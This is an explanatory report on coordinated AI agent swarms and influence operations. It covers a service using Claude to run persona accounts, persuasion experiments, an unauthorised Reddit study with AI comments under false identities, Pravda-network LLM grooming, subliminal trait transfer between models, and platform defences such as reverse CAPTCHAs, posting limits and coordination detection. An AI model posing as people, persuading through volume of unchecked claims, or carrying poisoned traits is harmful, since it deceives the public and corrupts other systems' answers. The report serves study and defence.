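Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money. They also forecast mass harassment, a retreat from public discussion, and LLM grooming, the practice of filling the web with text for AI systems to absorb. According to *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, from the University of British Columbia's UBC News, co-author Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, thinks full-scale swarms remain theoretical. He counts the deepfakes and invented news outlets of recent elections as early warning signs.

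### Operations that AI companies have caught

The closest known case to a swarm is a commercial service described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). Its operator used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political leaning. When an account came across a post, Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, based on what the client wanted. Claude also wrote the comments. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the service ran at least four separate campaigns.

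The accounts had lasting identities and shared goals, and they reacted to what others posted. As with an OpenClaw agent, a person wrote the persona and the model handled each case. However, Anthropic describes this kind of operation as only semi-autonomous.

The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but that wasn't necessarily a failure, because the service aimed for long-term contact and mostly promoted moderate views. The number of contacts doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

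Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some were much larger, but size turned out to be a poor guide to reach:

| Operation | Size or output | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Invented news sites, many of them covering the Democratic Republic of Congo | About 70 sites and over 250 commenting accounts | Early followers included many fake personas |
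| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of spread into real communities |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, from one person | No evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried it |
| Text for Russian state media | Articles, captions and scripts | From about 2,000 views for one Telegram post to material that went on air |

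The Malaysian platform shows why an operation's own numbers are unreliable. Its dashboards recorded millions of likes and views, but its fake accounts produced engagement on demand. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister. Anthropic could not verify the dashboard figures.

Most of these operations were also less advanced than a swarm. In Malaysia, Claude helped build the software that ran the accounts, rather than acting as an independent agent behind each one. The invented news sites were visibly coordinated, as botnets often are, and Anthropic noticed them when they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The Russian staff had the best distribution because their employers already had audiences. They used Claude for extra editorial work and did not need to simulate a crowd.

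Other operators are at least planning something closer to a swarm. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Their operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. In a planning document that OpenAI summarises, operators recommended trustworthy personas with everyday lives and natural-looking exchanges between accounts. The document does not show whether such accounts reached an audience. OpenAI found that most posts from another operation, which spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, got little or no engagement. Some uses remain crude, such as the batches of comments of up to ten words that OpenAI found in a campaign promoting President Marcos in the Philippines.

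A campaign can also gain credibility from the names of respected institutions, without simulating a crowd. The Council on Foreign Relations analysed a Russian operation, exposed by OpenAI, that appealed to readers more through such names than through numbers. Its posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram promoted an organisation called IBI and its "sovereignty index", which praises Russia. UNICEF denied being an IBI partner, and IBI has disputed press reporting on the affair.

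These reports probably give a distorted picture. An AI company sees only what people do with its own models, so it will miss a campaign that runs an open model on private computers. A careful operation is also harder to catch than a clumsy one. But Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so ordinary ones are presumably less impressive.

### Simulated agents on one team

A swarm of AI accounts takes little human labor to run only if nobody has to direct each account. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested how much direction agents need. They simulated a site like X with 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B. Ten campaigned for a political candidate and tried to spread a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles drawn from real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

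In the first setting, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also proposed tactics every five rounds, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a joint strategy. Each setting had three runs of 50 rounds.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
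| Similarity of campaigners' posts (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by other agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by other agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that just telling agents who their teammates are produces almost as much coordination as planning together. But according to their appendix, the prompt naming the teammates also contained explicit instructions to coordinate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being told to help them.

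In the first column, campaigners mostly re-shared their teammates' posts even though they didn't know who their teammates were. Each campaigner's teammates made up 18% of the other agents (nine of 49), but they received 82% of the campaigner's re-shares. Agents with the same goal may have chosen posts that served it, which would look like teamwork even if they never communicated.

The campaigners' posts were also very similar to one another, while similarity among the other agents' posts was only 0.61 to 0.63. Closer teamwork made the campaigners' posts slightly more uniform. Some similarity is unavoidable when ten agents promote one candidate, but a swarm is supposed to vary its wording, and this one would have been fairly easy to spot. An operator could tell the agents to vary their wording, but the study didn't test this.

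The results are weak evidence of how far a real campaign would spread. Campaigners made up a fifth of the population, a far larger share than any operation could have on X. The audience consisted of language models, and using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

The best evidence of how AI affects people's opinions comes from one-to-one conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations.

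In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, and the effects below are differences from that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
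|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. After about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, 43 of them tried again. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and was still 4.1 points below the AI's.

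The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

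Comments on social media are usually short, so the restricted AI is probably the better guide to what an agent could do there. The agent would have no special advantage over an excellent human debater, but an operator can run hundreds of copies of a model, and few campaigns could hire that many excellent debaters.

The effect also extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

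Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. This matters for swarms because an account with a lasting identity can return to the same people.

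### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

The same ability can help people drop false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported an experiment with 2,190 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the change was still there two months later.

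A model is well suited to this work because believers often cite obscure details that few people could answer on the spot. But the benefit depends on what the operator asks the model to do and whether its claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and in their own experiments some models were much less accurate than others.

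It is also unclear how well this would work in public. Schroeder and colleagues argue that helpful agents are at a disadvantage on social media because outrage spreads more easily there and honest operators can't pretend to be somebody else. The conspiracy dialogues didn't need outrage or disguise, but they did need people who were willing to discuss their beliefs, and someone scrolling through a feed hasn't agreed to do that.

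### The unauthorised experiment on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion outside the laboratory. The researchers used AI models to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. They posted the comments from ordinary-looking accounts without asking the community or telling it about the experiment. Some comments included false claims of personal experience, for instance as a survivor of sexual assault or a trauma counsellor. The community's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected strongly. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

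According to a draft of the results, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate. If this is right, models can persuade people in a real discussion as well as in a paid survey. But the figure was never peer-reviewed, and the comparison may not be fair because human commenters choose which posts to answer. People also visit that community to have their minds changed. Some readers may also have been moved by an invented biography, such as a survivor's story, rather than by an argument.

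The experiment deceived people who had not agreed to take part, and this ethical objection applies even if its results are accurate. The experiment shows that AI accounts can take part in a human forum under false identities. It does not reliably measure how persuasive they are, and it did not test whether several accounts that agree with each other are more persuasive than one.

### Several agents that agree

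In a conversation, a model persuades through what it writes, whereas a synthetic consensus is supposed to persuade by making it seem that many people agree, so it might succeed even with weak arguments. Evidence that models can persuade people in conversation therefore doesn't show that a synthetic consensus can.

In a 2024 study by Song and colleagues, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, participants discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several. People who talked with several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. The researchers kept the content of the conversation the same, so the number of agents itself seems to influence people's opinions.

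A chat with several agents is quite different from a feed in which a reader meets apparent strangers. The effect might be stronger in a feed, because people could take the accounts for independent humans, or weaker, because a reader can ignore a comment more easily than a group talking directly to them.

In Usman and Williamson's trials, four accounts persuaded other agents no better than one did, but no agent saw the four together. In the Song experiment, people faced the whole group in one discussion. Agreement may need to be visible all at once to have much effect.

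Schroeder and colleagues go further and say that citizens update their opinions based more on peer norms than on evidence. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues fit this claim rather badly, since participants were persuaded by the amount of apparent evidence. But those participants had no peers to observe, so the experiments can't show which influence is stronger. Settling that would require a feed in which real readers see the same arguments equally often, from either one account or several.

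### Elections and the limits of attention

A change of opinion does not necessarily change an election result. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a large influence operation on Twitter. Research cited by Schroeder and colleagues found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

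Schroeder and colleagues think the operation shows the limits of human labour, which made it expensive and slow to improve. Agents could write for each community separately and test many versions of a message. Sceptics reply that text was never scarce. They argue that people have limited time to read and most already hold views, and that a thousand new accounts would not change either fact. Hackenburg and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that content varies far more in how many people see it than in how strongly it persuades each one, and that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get without paying for it.

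A campaign's effect depends heavily on how many people give it their attention, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a campaign gets 1% of voters to have a conversation like the ones in those experiments. If the full 12.9-point effect lasted until election day, the average opinion in the electorate would move by 0.13 points out of 100. If only the 1.9 points that remained months later are counted, it would move by 0.02. Making the AI twice as persuasive would double these numbers, but reaching half the electorate instead of 1% would multiply them by 50. These are also shifts in opinion about a policy, and they may not change anyone's vote.

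So far, the evidence mostly favours sceptics who doubt that coordinated agents have much effect on opinion. The operations that AI companies have exposed produced a lot of text but drew little visible response, and their clearest way to reach an audience was through media outlets that already had one.

The argument from attention has gaps, though. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so whoever controls those systems already has an audience. A few hundred people might decide a close local vote, and twenty accounts can look like a majority in a small online group. Harassment can work even if only its target reads it, as when a thousand agents send abuse to one journalist.

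## How machine-written posts reach other AI systems

A machine-written post that no person reads can still influence people if an AI system takes it in through training or retrieval and passes it on. In training, a company collects the post along with billions of other pages and uses them to adjust a model. Months later, the effect can appear in any conversation with that model. In retrieval, a chatbot or agent searches the web while working on an answer, copies a page into its context and uses it to write the answer. This can happen minutes after publication, but the model stays the same, and the effect ends when searches no longer find the page. An agent that reads Moltbook's feed on each visit uses a form of retrieval.

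### A model trained on Moltbook

*The Moltbook Files*, from May 2026, is the most direct test of the training route. The researchers collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. They then fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the posts' titles and text, meaning they continued the finished model's training on this smaller set of texts. They did this at three strengths, from one pass through the posts to three, and let the training change more of the model at each step.

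They tested the results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions that can lead a model to pick a popular but false answer. The original model got 36.6% right.

| Strength of fine-tuning | After Moltbook posts | After Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

At the highest strength, training on Moltbook posts cut the truthfulness score from 0.366 to 0.187, and training on an equal number of Reddit posts cut it to about 0.21 (last column). Most of the drop therefore seems to come from fine-tuning an assistant on social media posts, whoever wrote them. The difference between Moltbook and Reddit at the highest strength is 22 questions out of 817, which could be due to chance, and at the lowest strength the Reddit model did worse.

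The control is limited because the researchers matched the number of posts but not the number of words, and assumed that people wrote the Reddit posts.

The researchers also asked the models questions designed to bring out harmful attitudes, and had DeepSeek-3.2 score the answers from 1 to 100. The original model scored 93. At medium strength, the score fell to 80 after Moltbook and 75 after Reddit, but the margins of error were 15 and 17 points respectively. At high strength, the Moltbook model scored 92.5. The paper describes a "consistent decline", which these numbers don't support.

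### A small share of a large training set

Fine-tuning on Moltbook alone shows how a model changes when the last text it trains on comes entirely from one site. A company building a new model would mix Moltbook with far more text from other sources, and would usually train the model to behave as an assistant afterwards. The collection's posts contain about 23 million tokens, which would be about one part in 430,000 of a 10-trillion-token training set. The same posts would therefore probably affect a new general-purpose model less than they affected the model in the experiment.

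Even if Moltbook posts are a tiny share of training data, they may be much of the text about how agents behave on forums. A later model could learn from them what an agent is expected to write there, though the experiment didn't test this.

Some posts are also harmful whatever views they express. The researchers' software found posts containing access keys, passwords and the word lists that unlock crypto wallets, all of which a model could memorise. Agents' links lead mostly to other Moltbook pages, so a program that collects training data by following links would keep finding more of them. *The Moltbook Files* recommends treating agent sites like any other unfiltered social media, with extra checks for leaked credentials and for pages that mostly link to one another.

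### Model collapse and its corrections

Before agent forums existed, researchers were already studying what happens when models train on other models' output. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when each generation trains on text generated by the previous one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in performance when successive models train on more and more AI-generated data.

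Small samples are one cause of this loss of variety. Suppose each generation estimates the variance of some quantity from ten numbers drawn from the previous generation's estimate, using the standard maximum-likelihood formula. The ten numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so the estimated variance shrinks by a tenth each time, on average. About 35% of it is left after 10 generations, and about 0.5% after 50. Text would correspondingly lose rare words, uncommon facts and minority views.

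This calculation assumes that each generation discards all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when researchers added synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. The web is closer to adding than replacing, because old human writing stays online.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises later work that continued the dispute, including one result in which collapse persisted even with a mixture of real and synthetic data, and an argument that keeping old data only delays collapse. Adding fresh human data in every generation seems safer, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research in which this prevented collapse.

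Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* mainly addresses errors that grow without limit, while the review's broader definition would also cover a model whose decline is lasting but limited.

Models can also amplify the quirks of earlier models' output, and this related problem is probably more relevant to the spread of views. If a model tends to write about its own consciousness, its posts could strengthen that habit in a later model. This is only a possibility, because the experiments on collapse did not use posts from agent forums.

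### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output doesn't mention it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure for studying subliminal learning. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any output that contains more than numbers. A "student" model then trains on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training.

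Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student shared a base model, meaning that both started from the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Their mathematical explanation is that if a little extra training has moved the teacher's weights in some direction, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to move the student's weights in a similar direction. This explanation doesn't apply to a student that started from different weights.

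Later work found that a shared base model is a strong advantage but not a requirement. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and design, though it was usually much weaker. In tests with small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared their teacher's base model named the animal more often than every comparison student, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% passed that test and the median gain was 0.8 points, though a few students gained much more, up to 61 points.

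Transfer between different models was more consistent when student models learned from the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. But a forum post contains only the words the model produced, so the weaker results with number lists are more relevant to posts.

It is also unclear how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model rather than the whole model. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did see it in that case. The surrounding text also mattered a great deal. One student named wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, and in 13% without that instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning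 Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that two Llama-3 students barely changed, even though the researchers could recover the teacher's instruction from the same data.

Conditions on Moltbook are very different from these. Its posts come from many models with many personas, and a new model would train on them mixed with unrelated text. The risk is higher for a company that fine-tunes a model mainly on posts by agents running that same model. Deleting every post that mentions an unwanted trait might not prevent the model from picking it up. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through ordinary text that researchers had already filtered.

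### The Pravda network

LLM grooming means filling the web with text meant for AI systems, which can take it in through training or retrieval. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. According to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, the sites don't produce original content. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that they republish material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network is therefore evidence about bulk publishing rather than about what agents choose to write.

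NewsGuard's report, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, describes 150 domains that target 49 countries. It cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024 from the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Publishing so much for so few readers makes more sense if the articles are meant for machines. Researchers from the American Sunlight Project say they coined the term "LLM grooming" for this practice, though they call the intent only "potential", in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

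At least one developer takes the training route seriously. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's makers removed the network's domains from their training data. The precaution is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any model has learned the network's claims in training.

### How often chatbots repeat its claims

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic study, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim.

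The citations depended heavily on the question:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The researchers conclude that the problem comes mostly from data voids, topics with few reliable sources. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented or repeated it. If the network had influenced the models more generally, its sites should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims.

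They also criticise NewsGuard's method. NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones and, they argue, did not distinguish answers that repeated a falsehood from answers that flagged it. These choices could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. The lower figure is also not very precise, because it rests on 13 questions and Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Even answers that didn't support a claim could mislead, since about a third of those that cited Pravda without endorsing it presented the site as one side in "conflicting reports".

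The two explanations are also compatible. An invented event has no honest coverage until somebody debunks it, so at first the only articles about it are false. A network that publishes millions of articles will often cover topics that have no honest coverage, whether or not it plans to. Lawfare describes how, once a false story has spread through fringe outlets, AI systems that collect and summarise their articles reinforce it. So the academic study is good evidence against widespread corruption of chatbots' answers, but not against a campaign that relies on obscure topics. Both tests used chatbots from early 2025, so neither percentage describes current systems.

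### Chatbots that cite an AI-written encyclopedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, in October 2025. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, GPT-5.2 cited it in tests by the Guardian a few months later, when asked about the Iranian government's links to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell and about the British historian Richard Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content has also appeared in Claude's answers.

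Rahul M (2026) notes in *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* that the citations appeared selectively, on obscure or sensitive topics. This fits the data-void explanation, because an encyclopedia that a model can easily extend will have entries on topics that few other pages cover.

A citation doesn't mean the answer was wrong, and these reports don't show how often Grokipedia appears across ordinary questions. But chatbots that cite Grokipedia could easily repeat its errors. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta writes that Grokipedia's original entry about her claimed her research team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says this was false and had already circulated among people, including in written testimony to Congress. A chatbot that cited the entry would have given the false claim a new source that looked more official.

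The Guardian's tests concerned an encyclopedia, not agents' posts, so they can't show how often chatbots cite Moltbook.

### A preference for machine-written text

When a search turns up both human and machine-written pages, a model may favour the machine-written ones. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested this in *AI–AI bias* (2025), using descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which product, paper or film to recommend. They showed each pair in both orders because some models often pick whichever text comes first.

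The table shows how often people and models preferred the machine-written version.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The comparison with people matters because machine-written text might be better. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so quality may explain part of the models' choices there. It explains their product choices poorly, because people mostly chose the human-written text for products. However, the figures for people come from only 13 research assistants, six for each type of item.

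The cause of the preference is unclear. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that the descriptions had no author labels, so the models may have been responding to something other than AI authorship. One possible explanation is that they favored a polished, complete style.

Models also don't seem to favour their own writing over other models' writing. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Žatuchin (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that models chose their own product descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the estimated advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public, so others can check the calculation.

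Žatuchin cites work by Wu and colleagues, who inferred rules describing the web content that Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer and found that 79 to 84% of the rules were the same for all three. If chatbots share these preferences, a publisher doesn't need a separate version of a page for each one.

This preference is less certain to affect ordinary web searches. In the experiments, models chose between two descriptions of one item, whereas a search engine first decides which pages a model sees. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

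### Whether constructive posts travel the same way

Either route can carry accurate and constructive posts as well as false or hostile ones. A search can find a tested software repair as easily as a rumour, and a preference for machine-written prose would help both.

The best evidence that constructive text reaches other AI systems comes from retrieval. In the academic study of the Pravda network, the chatbots never cited the network's sites on claims that major outlets had already debunked. This suggests that accurate pages can crowd out false ones, though the debunked claims were also broader, which may have made good sources easier to find. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports a later informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two false stories from NewsGuard's list and linked to fact-checkers. Both cases involve pages from news organisations and fact-checkers,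 so they don't show that corrections written by AI agents would work as well.

The same study recommends that search companies work with reputable news organisations to fill data voids before false stories do. An agent could help by publishing accurate, well-sourced pages on neglected topics, but the study did not test whether filling a gap changes chatbots' later answers. To test this properly, researchers would choose a set of neglected questions, publish good pages on a random half, and compare chatbots' answers before and after.

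There is much less evidence about training. The experiments on subliminal learning mostly used harmless preferences, such as a fondness for cats, so they don't show whether honesty or caution would pass between models in the same way. The training in *The Moltbook Files* used all kinds of posts together, so it can't show whether the technical guides and security warnings would have helped by themselves. It also left out the comments, where other agents sometimes cautioned readers about a post's advice.

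## What platforms can do

A platform can act on an agent's posts before people or other AI systems find them. It decides who may open an account, how much each account may post, which posts readers see and who earns money from them. Most available measures make manipulation slower and more expensive but don't prevent it, and several also block agents that do useful work.

### A test that only machines should pass

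Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are easy for people but hard for programs, to keep programs out. In February 2026, Moltbook introduced a reverse version to keep people out. When an agent tries to post, the site may send back a sum written in words and broken up with stray symbols, and it hides the post until the agent answers correctly. According to the instructions that Wilson and colleagues reproduce, the agent has five minutes to answer, and ten failures lead to suspension. Trusted agents and administrators skip the test, according to skills.cat's *moltbook bot*, an unofficial copy of the site's instructions.

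The test stops simple scripts that can't read the arithmetic puzzle, but it doesn't show whether an agent is acting autonomously. An agent that solves the puzzle can still post a manifesto dictated by its owner.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *aCAPTCHA*, found that a ten-line script could solve the puzzles in five similar open-source tests, so those tests don't require an agent. They propose three linked reading tasks with strict time limits. The agent reads a story and answers a question about it, then does the same with two more stories that refer back to the earlier ones. People read about five tokens a second and type about 0.9, so a person would need at least 106 seconds or so for a 500-token story with a five-token answer, with 100 seconds to read, 0.35 to decide and 5.6 to type. An agent could finish in a few seconds, so a 20-second limit would separate agents from people. Moltbook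 allows five minutes for a sum, which is plenty of time for a person.

Xu and colleagues simulated human performance from known reading speeds instead of testing real people. They concede that they can't exclude a person who uses software to complete the tasks in time. A stricter time limit would exclude more people, but also more agents that run on slow models.

There is no good evidence that Moltbook's test reduced spam. Zerhoudi and colleagues date the test to 25 February and compare the periods before and after. Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share that their software flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, or from about 1,000 posts a day to about 4,900. But Moltbook also loosened its rules on following other agents at that time, and *When Agents Talk* dates the test to early February. If the test was already running, both periods include it, and the comparison is weak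 evidence of its effect. Ayan, whose data run to 29 March, still could not tell autonomous agents from those that people directed or operated.

### Tying accounts to a person or an operator

Operators still needed an X account to sign up to Moltbook after Meta bought the site, according to DigitalToday. Verifying owners this way gives the site somebody to contact or ban, but one person can hold several X accounts, and people who don't want one can't sign up.

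Agent identifiers would work across many sites. Chan and colleagues proposed them in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) to show that an AI agent is taking part in an interaction, and possibly which agent it is. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, supplies part of the technology: an agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. This proves that the request came from whoever holds the secret key, but as Xu and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove whether the holder is a person, a script or an agent, since all three can use the same key.

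An identifier might have helped Scott Shambaugh after MJ Rathbun attacked him. If it had led to the operator through a trusted intermediary, he could have complained to somebody without the operator's name becoming public. But an operator who wants an agent to pass as a person will leave the identifier off, so identifiers are most useful where agents gain something by having one, such as a higher posting limit. Registration also burdens hobbyists, and a central register of operators would be a privacy risk.

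Personhood credentials prove that a user is human. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which an issuer, such as a government, checks that somebody is a real person and gives that person one credential. A website can then ask for cryptographic proof that a user holds a valid credential, without learning the user's name. The proof produces a different pseudonym on each site, so sites can't compare records. A person's pseudonym on any one site stays the same, so the site can notice when that person tries to open a second account.

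The credential shows that a person obtained it but doesn't show who writes the posts. Holders could rent theirs out or let an agent post for them. If one in 1,000 of a platform's ten million verified users did so, an operator could still run 10,000 accounts.

How much privacy users lose depends on how the issuer checks people. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks carry their own risks, and that thieves can take over verified accounts. Real-name rules would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The researchers suggest verified accounts that can post anonymously, repeated checks to catch stolen accounts, and a symbolic subscription fee. Even a small fee adds up for somebody with thousands of accounts, though it also burdens people who can't easily pay online.

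### Limits per account and per operator

Posting limits are the platform measure with the clearest evidence of working as intended. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average new agent's first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96.

Operators can get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts. If each new agent can publish three posts on its first day, an owner who registers 88 agents, the average number per owner that Wiz found on Moltbook, could publish 264 posts that day. A limit per operator would make all of an owner's agents share one allowance, so adding accounts would not allow more posts. Its effectiveness depends on how reliably the site can verify which accounts belong to the same operator. A company that runs agents for many customers would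 also need a larger allowance than a hobbyist.

Platforms also need to enforce limits in their software, not just state them in their instructions. Moltbook's half-hourly posting rule did not stop Hackerclaw's flood of slogans. Platforms can act against such accounts once they notice them. According to Li, bot farming on Moltbook fell sharply after the site intervened.

Unlike X and Reddit, Moltbook can also reduce posting volume by editing the instruction files that its agents fetch. This is fast and takes little effort, but it works only on agents that follow the instructions. It is also dangerous because, as Willison warned in Moltbook's first days, anyone who took over the site could send instructions to every agent that checks in.

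### Finding accounts that act together

To find coordinated accounts, detectors compare when accounts post, what words they use, and which posts or people they target.

Suppose two unrelated accounts each reply to 20 of the 10,000 posts on a site that day, picked at random. On average they will have 20 × 20/10,000, or 0.04, posts in common. If they have ten in common, chance is very unlikely to be the reason. Real users don't pick at random, though, and two strangers may both reply to the day's most popular posts. A good detector therefore gives more weight to two accounts replying to the same obscure post than to the same popular one.

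A detector that compares enough accounts will also find some that look alike by chance. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so even if only one unrelated pair in a billion looks suspiciously similar, the detector will find about 500.

The same problem arises with whole accounts. Assume 1% of a million accounts belong to swarms, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary accounts.

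| | In swarms | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 980,100 |

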